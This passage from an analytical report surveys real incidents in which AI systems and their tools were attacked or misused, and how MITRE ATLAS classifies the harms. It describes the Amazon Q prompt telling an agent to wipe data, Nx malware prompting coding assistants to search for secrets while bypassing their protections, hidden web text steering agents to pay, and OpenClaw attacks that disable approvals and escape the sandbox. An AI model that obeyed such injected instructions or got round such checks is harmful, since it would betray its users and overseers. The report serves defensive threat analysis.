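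The critics argued that Ray was unsafe even when it worked as designed, because operators predictably ignore such instructions or misunderstand their network settings, and one mistake was enough to give a stranger full control. Many automated scanners also skip disputed entries, so a company could get a clean scan and leave its cluster open. Oligo called this a "shadow vulnerability", which gave the campaign its name.

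Anyscale and its critics defined "vulnerability" differently. Anyscale was right if the word means a failure to behave as the maker promised, but the critics were right if it means a property that attackers can use against people who install the product in common ways. Attackers hijacked hundreds of clusters, which is strong evidence for the critics' view. Their definition is more useful for deciding what to fix this week. However, many useful programs run whatever code they receive, and listing them all would give a security team thousands of warnings about software already safely behind a firewall.

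Anyscale responded to the attacks by releasing a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. In late 2025 Ray also gained built-in authentication, which operators had to turn on themselves. This option helps careful operators who want extra protection, but most of the clusters in ShadowRay belonged to people who didn't know they needed to keep them off the open internet.

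## Incidents in which assistants and their plug-ins were turned on users and third parties

The attackers who took over Ray clusters mostly wanted computing power. Others have targeted AI applications for their access to email and files. In the best-documented of these cases, the attackers got in through software that developers install alongside the model.

### The copied Postmark server

Companies use Postmark to send email such as receipts, password resets and newsletters. Postmark had published on GitHub an MCP server that let an AI agent send email through a Postmark account. It had not published the server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, so the name "postmark-mcp" was available there. In September 2025 somebody else registered the name and uploaded a copy of Postmark's code.

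The first 15 versions worked as intended. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, version 1.0.16 included an extra line of code that added an outside address to the BCC field of every message the server sent. When an agent using this version emailed a customer, the customer received the message as usual and couldn't see that a copy had also gone to the attacker. When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads, but the package kept working at companies that had already installed it.

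The victim system was each company's agent, together with its email tool and Postmark account. Postmark said that its service was unaffected and that it had nothing to do with the package. The attack exposed the companies' correspondence and reduced the privacy of the people they wrote to. MITRE points out that receipts and similar messages could reveal clients' private information, and newsletters could reveal the client list. Password resets are probably more dangerous, because an attacker who receives a copy of every reset email can request a reset for a customer's account and use the link before the customer does.

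The attack needed no prompt injection. The agent gave the tool a recipient, a subject and some text, and the tool's code then added the extra address. Just as much email would have leaked if the model had resisted every hostile instruction. In Invariant Labs' exercise with poisoned tool descriptions, by contrast, the email was misdirected only because the model followed the attacker's text.

The same line of code in an ordinary email library would have stolen messages without any AI. Koi argues that agents make the problem worse because they call a tool hundreds of times without checking whether something is wrong, but a person sending email through this server would not have seen the extra address either. AI mattered here mainly because it gave companies a reason to connect a stranger's program to their email.

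### How many emails the attacker received

Koi estimated that the attacker received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It acknowledged that it was guessing: it started from 1,500 downloads a week, supposed that 20% were in active use, treated those as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*, from Expert Insights, gives the same range as a total instead of a daily rate, though it adds that the real scope is unknown and may have been smaller. Koi's rate would give a much larger total, 27,000 to 135,000 emails, over the nine days between the malicious release and the appearance of OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages.

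The download figure is also doubtful. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, and that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi wrote that such a tool could be legitimate "for months". According to MITRE's record, which cites only Koi, the attacker waited until the package passed 1,000 downloads a week. If The Hacker News has the dates right, the package was harmless for only two days and had no full week of downloads to count before it turned malicious. These specific dates are more credible than an undated "months", and they suggest that the attacker was in a hurry rather than patiently building trust.

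Download counts also overstate the number of users, because one developer may download many versions and automated systems copy new packages. If, hypothetically, each user had downloaded ten versions, the 1,643 downloads would represent about 164 users. Applying Koi's 20% would then leave about 33 active users, compared with the estimate of 300 organisations.

There is much stronger evidence that the attack happened than of how large it was. OSV's entry, which draws on Google's open-source security team, also records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16 and sent out email data by BCC. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* page also classes a later version, 1.0.18, as malware. But Koi, MITRE and Postmark do not name any company whose email the attacker read, or any customer who lost money as a result.

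### Amazon Q and a prompt to delete everything

Two months before the Postmark attack, somebody tried to use Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant, to destroy its users' data. Many programmers run the assistant as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. On 13 July 2025 a GitHub user exploited an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the extension's repository. Amazon included the code in the version it released four days later.

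According to MITRE's record, the code was supposed to start an Amazon Q agent on the programmer's computer with every tool trusted and questions to the programmer turned off. The agent's prompt told it to return the computer to "a near-factory state". It was to start with the programmer's home directory, then find any Amazon cloud accounts the programmer was logged in to and delete servers, stored files and user accounts there. If the programmer worked on a live website, the site's customers might have lost their data as well.

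The code contained a syntax error and never ran. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July, and by 25 July it had withdrawn the release and published a clean one. The company said the attack had not affected any customer's systems. Without the error, the outcome would have depended on how many people installed that version in the eight days it was available and how many of their agents followed the prompt.

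### Nx and the assistants already on the computer

A month later, another attacker made a similar idea work. Nx, a tool that helps programmers build large projects, has about 4 million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). According to the official security advisory, cited in Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, the attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub tasks that let an outsider insert commands, and used it to obtain the token that gave permission to publish Nx on npm. Snyk, another software-security company, reports that on 24 August 2025 a malicious change made the project's automation send that token to the attacker's server.

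The attacker then published malicious versions directly to npm without changing the source code on GitHub, so a programmer who checked the source would have seen nothing wrong. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, which sells protection for automated software builds, says the attack began at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August. The malicious versions stayed on npm for just over five hours.

Installing one of the compromised Nx packages immediately ran a script that looked for cryptocurrency wallets, private keys, and access tokens for GitHub and npm. The script also checked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, which can read files and run commands for a programmer. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* explains that if the script found one of these assistants, it prompted the assistant to search for the same kinds of data. JFrog adds that the script used a setting that bypassed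 the assistants' built-in protections. The script then used the victim's own GitHub token to create a public repository and upload the stolen data there. The data was encoded several times but not encrypted, so anyone who found the repository could decode it.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a computer instead of bringing their own. The comparison is apt because security software may ignore a coding assistant that reads files, as it is designed to do. An attacker can also describe a secret in a sentence and have the model recognise it, which is easier than writing a search rule for every kind of file.

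The assistants did not give the attacker any new permissions, though. The script was already running with the programmer's access and could open the same files itself, whereas Hardy's compiler could write to a file that the customer could not. The script also gave the assistant its instructions directly, as a user would, so it did not need to hide them in a document.

Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack exposed sensitive data from more than 1,700 users and over 6,700 private repositories. The user count is much better evidence than a download figure because it includes only people whose data was exposed. At 4 million downloads a week, Nx would normally have about 119,000 downloads in five hours, some 70 times the number of affected users. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

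It is much less clear how many of the 1,700 lost anything because of an assistant. The malware could use an assistant only on computers that had one installed, and JFrog says only that it "attempted" to do so. Socket lists the theft of tokens and keys separately from the AI searches, so the malware could probably have taken much of the data without any model. The exposure is well documented, but AI's share of it is not, nor is the amount of money lost from stolen wallets.

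### SesameOp and an AI service used as a mailbox

Some attackers who control a computer inside an organisation send it commands through a well-known service, because connections to an unknown server may attract attention. Microsoft (2025) described malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service. Microsoft's incident responders found the malware, which they named SesameOp, in July 2025 while investigating a break-in that had gone unnoticed for several months.

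The SesameOp malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers define custom assistants and store messages for them. The attackers used each assistant's description field as a label. The malware regularly fetched the list of assistants and waited if the label was "SLEEP". If it was "Payload", the malware downloaded a message containing a command, decrypted it and ran the command on the infected computer. It then posted the encrypted output as a new message and created another assistant labelled "Result" so that the attackers could find it.

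No language model was involved, and OpenAI confirmed after reviewing the account that it had not used any. The attackers could have done much the same with any online service that stores text. They probably chose OpenAI's mainly because many companies expect their computers to connect to it.

SesameOp therefore fits External Harms poorly, because the attackers did not take over anybody's assistant. They used an account that OpenAI later disabled, and Microsoft does not suggest they stole it from a customer. The harm came from the break-in, which Microsoft thinks was for espionage, though it does not report what the attackers took or how many organisations they entered.

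Disabling the account cut off the channel, but that remedy would not always work. In an exercise that MITRE dates to February 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point passed commands through the public web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot. They needed no account, so there was no key to revoke. The assistant fetched the attackers' web address and returned the commands in its answer.

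### Reports from 2026

By 2026 attackers were also trying to use agents that can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This resembles the bank-details fraud, except that an agent with access to a wallet can pay without an employee.

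The websites are good evidence that somebody is trying the attack, but they don't establish that an agent has paid. If a page gives a wallet address, investigators can often see on a public ledger whether money arrived there, but a person could have sent it. To show that an agent sent it, they would also need logs of the agent reading the page and then making the payment.

In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. This is worrying because a working tool would let people with little skill copy the attack, but the report is only evidence that criminals are preparing, not that they have caused losses.

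The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) covers a warning from CERT-In, India's national computer-incident response team, about attacks that abuse trusted business processes. The criminals used AI to help carry out these attacks, so the unauthorised payments are not evidence that anyone has hijacked a victim's agent.

Attackers also continued to imitate MCP servers. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), published in June, describes an npm package that copied the name of a server for connecting agents to a database. On installation, before any agent could use the package, its code sent out the computer's name, which does little damage by itself but could help an attacker choose targets. Earlier, in November 2025, a worm compromised the MCP server package of Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark. Agents may have been able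 to use that package before the worm's code ran. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) reports that the code stole tokens.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models more than 16 million queries, and had trained their own models on the answers. Of the 2026 incidents in MITRE's July release, this one has the largest numbers. MITRE files it under AI Intellectual Property Theft, but also under Societal Harm and User Harm, because the new models may lack Claude's safeguards. The number of queries indicates how much the companies took from Claude, but not whether anyone has since used the new models to hurt someone.

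### The incidents compared

Where MITRE has assigned a label, the last column gives it. The other labels are the most natural reading of its definitions.

| Incident and date | Route | Number affected | Confirmed harm | ATLAS sub-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Malicious prompt in an official release | None, according to Amazon | None, because the code failed to run | None; an attempt at data destruction |
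| Nx, August 2025 | Malicious package that also prompted local assistants | More than 1,700 users and 6,700 private repositories | Exposure of private data; AI's share unknown | User Harm, and Financial Harm if thieves emptied wallets |
| Postmark copy, September 2025 | Malicious update to an MCP server | Unknown; 1,643 downloads | Code that copied email; no named victim or loss | External Harms, with no sub-type (MITRE) |
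| SesameOp, found July 2025 | Commands stored in an OpenAI account | At least one organisation | A break-in lasting months; no stated loss | Poor fit |
| Websites aimed at paying agents, reported July 2026 | Hidden text on web pages | Unknown | None established | Financial Harm, if an agent pays |
| Imitation database server, June 2026 | Package that ran on installation | Unknown | None recorded; the code sent out computer names | Poor fit |
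| Copying of Claude, reported February 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | One company, Anthropic | Answers used to train rival models; no stated financial loss | AI Intellectual Property Theft, Societal Harm, User Harm (MITRE) |

### What incident reports can prove

These reports show, as exercises can't, that people with no research purpose have put malicious code into agents' tools, used strangers' coding assistants to look for secrets, and written web pages to trick agents into paying. The Nx attack and the Postmark copy also reached the public before anybody stopped them.

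The reports are much less useful for judging which attacks are common. Any security company can download and examine a malicious package that an attacker has published. If a hostile email tricks one company's assistant, the evidence stays in that company's inbox and logs, and the company may never look for it or may prefer not to publish it. Attacks through public packages will therefore be overrepresented. This could explain why none of the four 2025 incidents in the table relied on indirect prompt injection, so the table doesn't show that criminals avoid it.

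Security vendors also write most of these reports. Koi's article on the Postmark copy ends by recommending Koi's product, and several of the companies that analysed Nx sell protection against malicious packages. This commercial interest is little reason to doubt their account of the code, since rivals can inspect the same package and have an incentive to point out mistakes. It is a better reason to doubt estimates that nobody else can check, such as Koi's figure for stolen emails. Vendors also rarely see victims' bank statements, so even an honest vendor may have nothing to report about losses.

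MITRE's harm labels do not show whether harm occurred, because MITRE also applies them to harm that might happen. In the Postmark record, the External Harms entry describes what the stolen emails "may include". MITRE uses the same label for EchoLeak, a 2025 exercise in which researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak company data, although MITRE reports no evidence that real attackers used the flaw. MITRE's choice of sub-type can also be hard to predict. It filed the sexual images from the Storm-2139 case under Societal Harm, although they hurt particular people and User Harm seems to fit better.

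Some older ATLAS records contain better evidence. In one, a man used stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs to get past ID.me, a facial recognition service that checks identities for California's unemployment office. He filed at least 180 fraudulent claims, the state approved dozens of them, and he received at least $3.4 million. The system was not a language model, but the record connects the deception of an AI system to a specific victim and a sum of money.

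Companies that installed the Postmark copy could produce similar evidence. Koi and Postmark both advised them to check their email logs, and Koi published the attacker's address. A company could search its logs for that address and list every message sent there and every customer those messages mentioned. Comparing that list with later account takeovers or false invoices would help show which customers the attacker went on to harm.

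## What case collections and misuse records show in aggregate

An incident report can show that one attack happened, but not how common such attacks are. The closest evidence on frequency comes from MITRE's case studies, Anthropic's records of accounts it banned, and government agencies' reports on intrusions they responded to. None of these organisations set out to measure how often attackers harm people through someone else's AI system.

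### The ATLAS cases by type of harm

The ATLAS collection grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 68 in MITRE's July 2026 release. The table shows the number of cases under four of the sub-techniques in PromptRiskDB's May 2026 copy of the catalogue, along with the maturity grades from July.

| Sub-technique | Incidents, language models | Incidents, other AI | Exercises, language models | Exercises, other AI | Total | Grade in July 2026 |
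|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 | Realized |
| User Harm | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 12 | Realized |
| Societal Harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Realized |
| Reputational Harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Demonstrated |

MITRE also classes AI Intellectual Property Theft and External Harms itself as "realized". It has applied the theft label to at least three cases: three Chinese companies' copying of Claude, an exercise in which researchers replicated commercial translation services, and a record of how a malicious programming notebook could steal model files from a user's Google Drive.

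The rows in the table add up to 24, but they contain only 22 different cases, because the copying of Claude and Lumia's extraction of login tokens each appear twice. Of the 16 cases that involve language models, 14 are exercises and two are incidents. The proportions are reversed for other kinds of AI, where five of the six cases are incidents. (ShadowRay is among those five because Ray clusters run models of many kinds.)

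In this part of the catalogue, at least ten of the 14 language-model exercises by researchers used prompt injection, but neither of the real incidents did. In the LLMjacking case the attackers stole credentials, and in the Claude case the companies opened fraudulent accounts. This may be because criminals find stolen access easier to sell, but victims are also much more likely to notice a huge bill than a manipulated answer, so some prompt injection attacks may go unreported.

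Even cases labeled as incidents do not always involve a known loss. In one of the two User Harm incidents, phishing sites with altered brand logos fooled one part of a detection system, but according to MITRE, other parts flagged the sites. One of the Financial Harm incidents is ProKYC, a deepfake tool that criminals could buy to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE describes how a buyer could use the tool but does not report a theft committed with it.

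MITRE gives a sum that attackers actually took in only two of the seven incidents, both frauds against facial recognition. The man who got past ID.me's checks later received a prison sentence of six years and nine months for that fraud and another. Cases like his produce good evidence because a prosecutor has to prove who lost the money. Sysdig's figure for LLMjacking is a worst-case estimate, and Oligo's for ShadowRay is the value of the machines.

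MITRE added 11 cases in June and July (ten exercises and one incident), so the counts in the table are minimums for the July release. The new incident, Storm-2139, also began with stolen keys. MITRE filed it under Societal Harm, which had only one case in May.

PromptRiskDB appears to use case counts to rank the sub-techniques. Its priority scores are 150 for User Harm, 130 for Financial Harm, 80 for Reputational Harm and 50 for Societal Harm. These are consistent with a rule that gives ten points for each case, 30 for a "realized" grade or 20 for a "demonstrated" one, and five for each related risk. If that is the rule, User Harm ranks first mainly because researchers have published more exercises about it.

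### How one label can change a grade

MITRE seems to have graded Societal Harm as only "feasible" in version 5.1.0, from late 2025. The grade later changed to "realized", probably because of the copying of Claude. MITRE created the record of that case on 31 March 2026, and it was the only case under Societal Harm in May.

Reputational Harm has a lower grade because its only case is an exercise. Researchers at Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the original developer's. MITRE reasons that people who received false answers might lose trust in that developer.

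The attack on Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, is much better known but is missing here. MITRE's record of it ends with Erode AI Model Integrity and includes no external harm. Adding Reputational Harm to that record would raise the grade to "realized", because one real incident is enough. The "demonstrated" grade therefore reflects how MITRE labelled an old case and is poor evidence that attackers have yet to embarrass a company through its AI.

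The grades can also make an attack look more established than it is. The main steps in the bank-details attack on Copilot are indirect prompt injection, poisoning of a document store and manipulation of citations, and the July release grades all three as only "demonstrated". It grades the last step, Financial Harm, as "realized" because of other attacks, such as the tax fraud. A manager who looked only at that last grade might conclude that criminals had already stolen money the way the Copilot attack does.

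### Whether copying Claude was a societal harm

According to MITRE, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to try to reproduce Claude's skills in agentic reasoning, coding, and using tools and computers. They sent about 16 million queries through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. At that rate, many accounts could have looked like those of ordinary busy customers.

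The campaigns fit AI Intellectual Property Theft well, because the companies took something valuable that Anthropic had paid to develop. They fit Societal Harm much less well. The public would suffer only if one of the companies offered a model that had skills learned from Claude but lacked adequate protections, and somebody then used it to do damage that would have been harder with another model. MITRE mentions biological weapons, disinformation, hacking and mass surveillance as possible uses, but reports no case of anyone using the copied skills for them.

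MITRE argues, following Anthropic, that distilled models lack the original's safeguards. This is partly right, because some of Claude's protections are separate classifiers that look for dangerous use, and training on Claude's answers does not copy them. But a distilled model could learn to refuse some requests if those answers included refusals, and its developer could add other protections.

MITRE's definition covers harms that "might generate harmful outcomes" for the public, so it can include harm that has not happened yet. The label is defensible on that reading, but the theft of almost any capable model would then count as a societal harm, and a "realized" grade would mean only that the theft happened.

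The evidence is also one-sided, because MITRE cites only Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic's logs are a good source for the number of accounts and queries, but they can't establish what later happened to members of the public. Storm-2139 is a stronger example of harm to people outside the system, because users had already made the sexual images.

### Anthropic's record of banned accounts

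Anthropic has also published the largest detailed record of how attackers use a language model. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done and matched the activity to techniques in version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

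Most users wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) involved malware development, and 84% involved some form of avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

The Impact tactic made up 2.8% of the observations, or about 390. This share doesn't measure how often the attacks caused harm, because Anthropic may never see the damage if somebody uses Claude to write ransomware and then runs it without Claude's help. Anthropic may also ban an account before its owner attacks anyone. The two catalogues also define "Impact" differently. In ATT&CK it includes destroying a company's data, which may not harm anyone else, while copying customers' records out of a network counts as Exfiltration.

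### The risk score

Guru and colleagues gave every account a score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model helped, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Anthropic's score adds its parts, whereas many traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, which makes the whole risk zero if any one of them is zero.

The table shows the effect of this in a simplified version that gives each part an invented mark out of ten and weights the parts equally. Both results are scaled to 100.

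| Hypothetical account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Score if multiplied | Score if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner accidentally makes an exploit that can spread by itself | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| A criminal builds working malware but has no known victim | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A criminal gets slight help with a damaging attack | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 50 |

Guru and colleagues rejected multiplication because it would hide the first two accounts, and they wanted to notice dangerous activity before it produced a victim. The drawback is that very different accounts can receive the same score. Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

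The study's most striking result therefore needs careful reading. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Some of this increase probably reflects a real change, because users asked for more help with work inside networks they had already entered. For example, requests for account discovery rose by 8.9%, while requests for developing capabilities fell by 12%.

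But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share of serious accounts can also rise without any increase in their number. If the sample had 100 serious accounts in each half of the year, and the number of minor ones fell from 200 to 79, the serious share would rise from 33% to 56%. The result is good evidence that the mix of accounts Anthropic studied became more worrying, but weaker evidence about attackers in general.

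### An espionage group with an ordinary profile

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Counting its techniques would not have revealed how dangerous it was, because although it used 30, compared with a median of 16, several low-risk users used more.

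The group stood out because of the software it built around the model. It ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a system designed for security testing and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools through MCP servers. The agent could then run a tool, read the result, choose the next step and continue with little human involvement. Without this software, a user might have asked Claude about the same 30 techniques one at a time and carried out each step by hand.

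Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques was a weak guide to the risk score. The correlation was only 0.27, so technique counts accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The user's technical skill was almost as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.28 after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score. Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. Users who asked for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

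These comparisons depend on a score that Anthropic designed, and one of its three parts is how much the model contributed, so a group that hands most of an attack to Claude will score highly on that part. The evidence from GTG-1002's break-ins does not depend on the score, and it is a good reason not to treat a long list of techniques as a measure of danger. Step counts in ATLAS call for the same caution, since the Copilot exercise has 14 recorded steps and the $3.4 million ID.me fraud has three.

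Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to include autonomous coordination of an attack, which had no identifier in version 18. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion, the largest category in Anthropic's study, into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Anyone who repeats the study with a newer version of ATT&CK will have to convert the old labels before comparing the results.

### Agent frameworks in government reports

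By November 2026, government agencies were also seeing attacks that agents had partly carried out. In its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, says it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving programs such as ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike. These programs use language-model agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

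Britain's NCSC reported a similar pattern. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), by the agency's chief technology officer, quotes the NCSC's description of agents trying to exploit one internet-facing service after another in quick succession. Some services went down, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold from which an agent or a person could continue.

Both agencies found that the attackers' methods were familiar. CISA explained that the frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. This is compatible with Anthropic's view that ATT&CK is missing something important. An agent that uses only well-known techniques can still be unusually dangerous if it tries them against a thousand organisations in a night, and a list of techniques doesn't record how many organisations were attacked.

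Both agencies work directly with victims, so their reports are strong evidence that agent-driven intrusions are happening. They are much weaker evidence about external harm in MITRE's sense. CISA does not count the incidents, estimate losses or identify the models the attackers used. Without knowing the model, we cannot tell whether an attacker abused someone's AI application through stolen access or ran a free model on a rented server, which would involve no victim AI system. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers as well as open models.

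The same uncertainty applies to a breach of the Mexican government's systems. In October 2026, MITRE added this "AI-assisted breach" to ATT&CK as a campaign, its term for a set of related intrusions over a particular period. ATT&CK lists only 61 campaigns, so MITRE evidently considered the breach important. But "assisted" could mean that a hacker used a model to correct a script or that a hacker's agent ran most of the operation. None of the case studies that MITRE added to ATLAS between January and July 2026 describes the breach. Leaving it out makes sense if AI was only the attacker's tool, but not if the company that supplied the model was also a victim.

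### Whether a misused provider is a victim

If an attacker pays for an account with an AI company and uses the model to break into a hospital, the hospital is plainly a victim. The attack is also an external harm in MITRE's sense only if the AI company's service counts as a "victim system".

MITRE's wording offers some support for counting misuse through ordinary user access. The definition requires attackers to "abuse their access", and people can abuse access they obtained legitimately. Tay's attackers, for example, used ordinary Twitter accounts. MITRE's entry for direct prompt injection also covers a user who wants "to misuse the LLM itself, as for example to generate harmful content". In the record of the Claude campaigns, MITRE names Claude as the target, although the companies got their answers by querying it as any customer would.

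If the AI company recorded the case in ATLAS, other providers could learn what to look for. The hospital can see that somebody broke in, but only the company can see the prompts. It would also seem odd to include the attack if the intruder had used a stolen key but exclude it if they had paid $20 for an account, since the hospital's losses are the same.

The opposing argument is that the provider has not lost control of anything. It sold access to a model, the model worked, and the customer used it to commit a crime. When bank robbers escape in a hired car, the hire company is not usually called a victim of the robbery. Treating the provider as a victim could also distract from its responsibility, for instance if it ignored obvious warnings about the account.

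Several analysts distinguish misuse of AI systems from attacks on them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "AI misuse" and "attacks on AI systems" as separate mechanisms. Guru and colleagues mapped their banned accounts to ATT&CK, which emphasises the networks the users attacked. LAMEHUG is malware that used a language model to write commands for infected computers, and MITRE similarly listed its target as Ukraine's security and defence sector, not the model or its provider.

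A broad definition would also make the category much less useful. The May copy of ATLAS has 22 different cases under the four harms in the table, while Anthropic's study alone has 832 accounts. If each account became a case, External Harms would mostly be a record of people using AI to commit crimes, and attacks on other people's AI applications would be hard to find. The category would also include fraud committed with a hosted model but exclude the same fraud committed with an equally good model that the criminal had downloaded.

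A reasonable compromise is to count the provider as a victim only if the attacker had to defeat the provider's controls. The table shows the result of this rule for the main ways of getting a model.

| How the attacker gets the model | Possible victim system | External harm under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open model | None | No |
| Steals a customer's key | The customer's account | Yes |
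| Opens an ordinary account and makes requests the model freely answers | The provider's service | No |
| Opens an ordinary account and gets around the model's safeguards | The provider's service | Yes |
| Opens many accounts under false identities | The provider's service | Yes |

This rule includes the copying of Claude and excludes customers who only misuse what they bought. Awkwardly, it also means that a provider with no safeguards could never be a victim of its own customers. That seems acceptable, because those customers have no safeguards to get around. Deciding whether someone got around a safeguard will be harder. A hacker who falsely claims to be a security tester has deceived the model, but investigators might reasonably disagree about whether lying in a prompt counts as defeating a control.

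### How cases enter each collection

MITRE wants to explain how attacks work, so it has good reason to choose varied and instructive cases. A tenth theft of a cloud key would teach defenders little new, so it is unlikely to get its own record even if such thefts are becoming more common. Researchers also publish exercises on products that many people recognise. Three of the ten User Harm exercises come from one security blog, Embrace the Red, so a few more posts there could noticeably change the totals.

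The number of cases MITRE adds to ATLAS in a month also does not show how many attacks happened that month. Of the 11 cases it added in June and July 2026, eight describe events from 2025 or earlier.

Anthropic's study includes only people who used Claude, broke the company's rules on hacking and were caught. Guru and colleagues then chose accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, which probably favoured long, technical sessions. That may partly explain why 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. Someone who asked for a single scam email would be less likely to appear, as would anyone who switched to an open model to avoid being watched. The study also treats each account as one actor, but the three companies that copied Claude had about 24,000 accounts between them.

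CISA and the NCSC learn about attacks on organisations that report to them or that they help to protect, so governments and essential services will be overrepresented. They also have to recognise that an agent was involved. CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, which is a sensible way to find a fast, noisy framework. If an attacker told the same agent to work slowly, it would be harder to distinguish from a person, and the agencies might record the intrusion without mentioning AI.

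## Applying the framework to a language-model application

A company can use ATLAS for threat modelling, which means listing how someone could misuse an application and who would be harmed, before an attack happens. This works best when ATLAS has entries that fit the application, and MITRE has written most of its entries for language models since 2023.

### How the language-model entries grew

The October 2023 batch of techniques covered prompt injection, jailbreaks and "LLM Plugin Compromise", the misuse of a model's connections to other software. In March 2025, MITRE added eight techniques and four sub-techniques from Zenity Labs, which had kept its own list of attacks on generative AI since October 2024.

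MITRE added the first large set of agent entries to ATLAS in September 2025. It lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques in that release, and Zenity, which helped write them, counts 14 that focus on agents. The new entries cover planting text in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and sending data out through those tools. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, a name that describes the attacker's action and isn't tied to one kind of product. The September release had 66 techniques. By November there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

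The 2026 entries often describe attacks that happened months earlier. The table lists when MITRE created some of the entries, alongside attacks that fit them.

| ATLAS entry | Created | Earlier attack that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy AI Agent | January 2026 | The Amazon Q prompt, July 2025 |
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | March 2026 | The Postmark copy, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions | July 2026 | Invariant Labs' bogus adding tool, 2025 |
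| AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation | July 2026 | The Postmark copy, September 2025 |

An analyst who wrote up the Postmark copy in the week it came to light would probably have classified it only as a supply-chain compromise. The newer entries separate a tool whose description misleads the model from a tool whose code misbehaves whatever the model does, and the two need different defences. Monthly releases get updates to defenders faster, as Cunningham and Dotter say, but the new distinctions also make old threat models out of date. A company that mapped its application in 2024 now has a lot of relabelling to do.

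### MITRE's search for shared steps in OpenClaw

MITRE published its investigation of the OpenClaw agent on 9 February 2026, fifteen days after the first of the four attacks it covers. Researchers carried out all four; in one they found the open control panels, and in another they published the poisoned skill.

In the third attack, which took milliseconds, the victim only had to click a link. The hostile page made the victim's browser send a request to the OpenClaw gateway, the program on the victim's computer that passes messages to the agent. This old technique, called cross-site request forgery, works when a service trusts any request from the user's browser. The researchers could then change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for approval, escape its isolated environment and run commands directly on the machine.

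The fourth was HiddenLayer's web page, which contained hidden text imitating the special markers that OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input. The model therefore treated the text as part of its control scheme and called a tool that could run any command.

MITRE drew the attacks as one graph and looked for recurring techniques. It found three: prompt injection (direct and indirect), the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques". If most routes to a harmful result pass through the same step, blocking that step prevents more attacks than blocking a step that only one attack needs.

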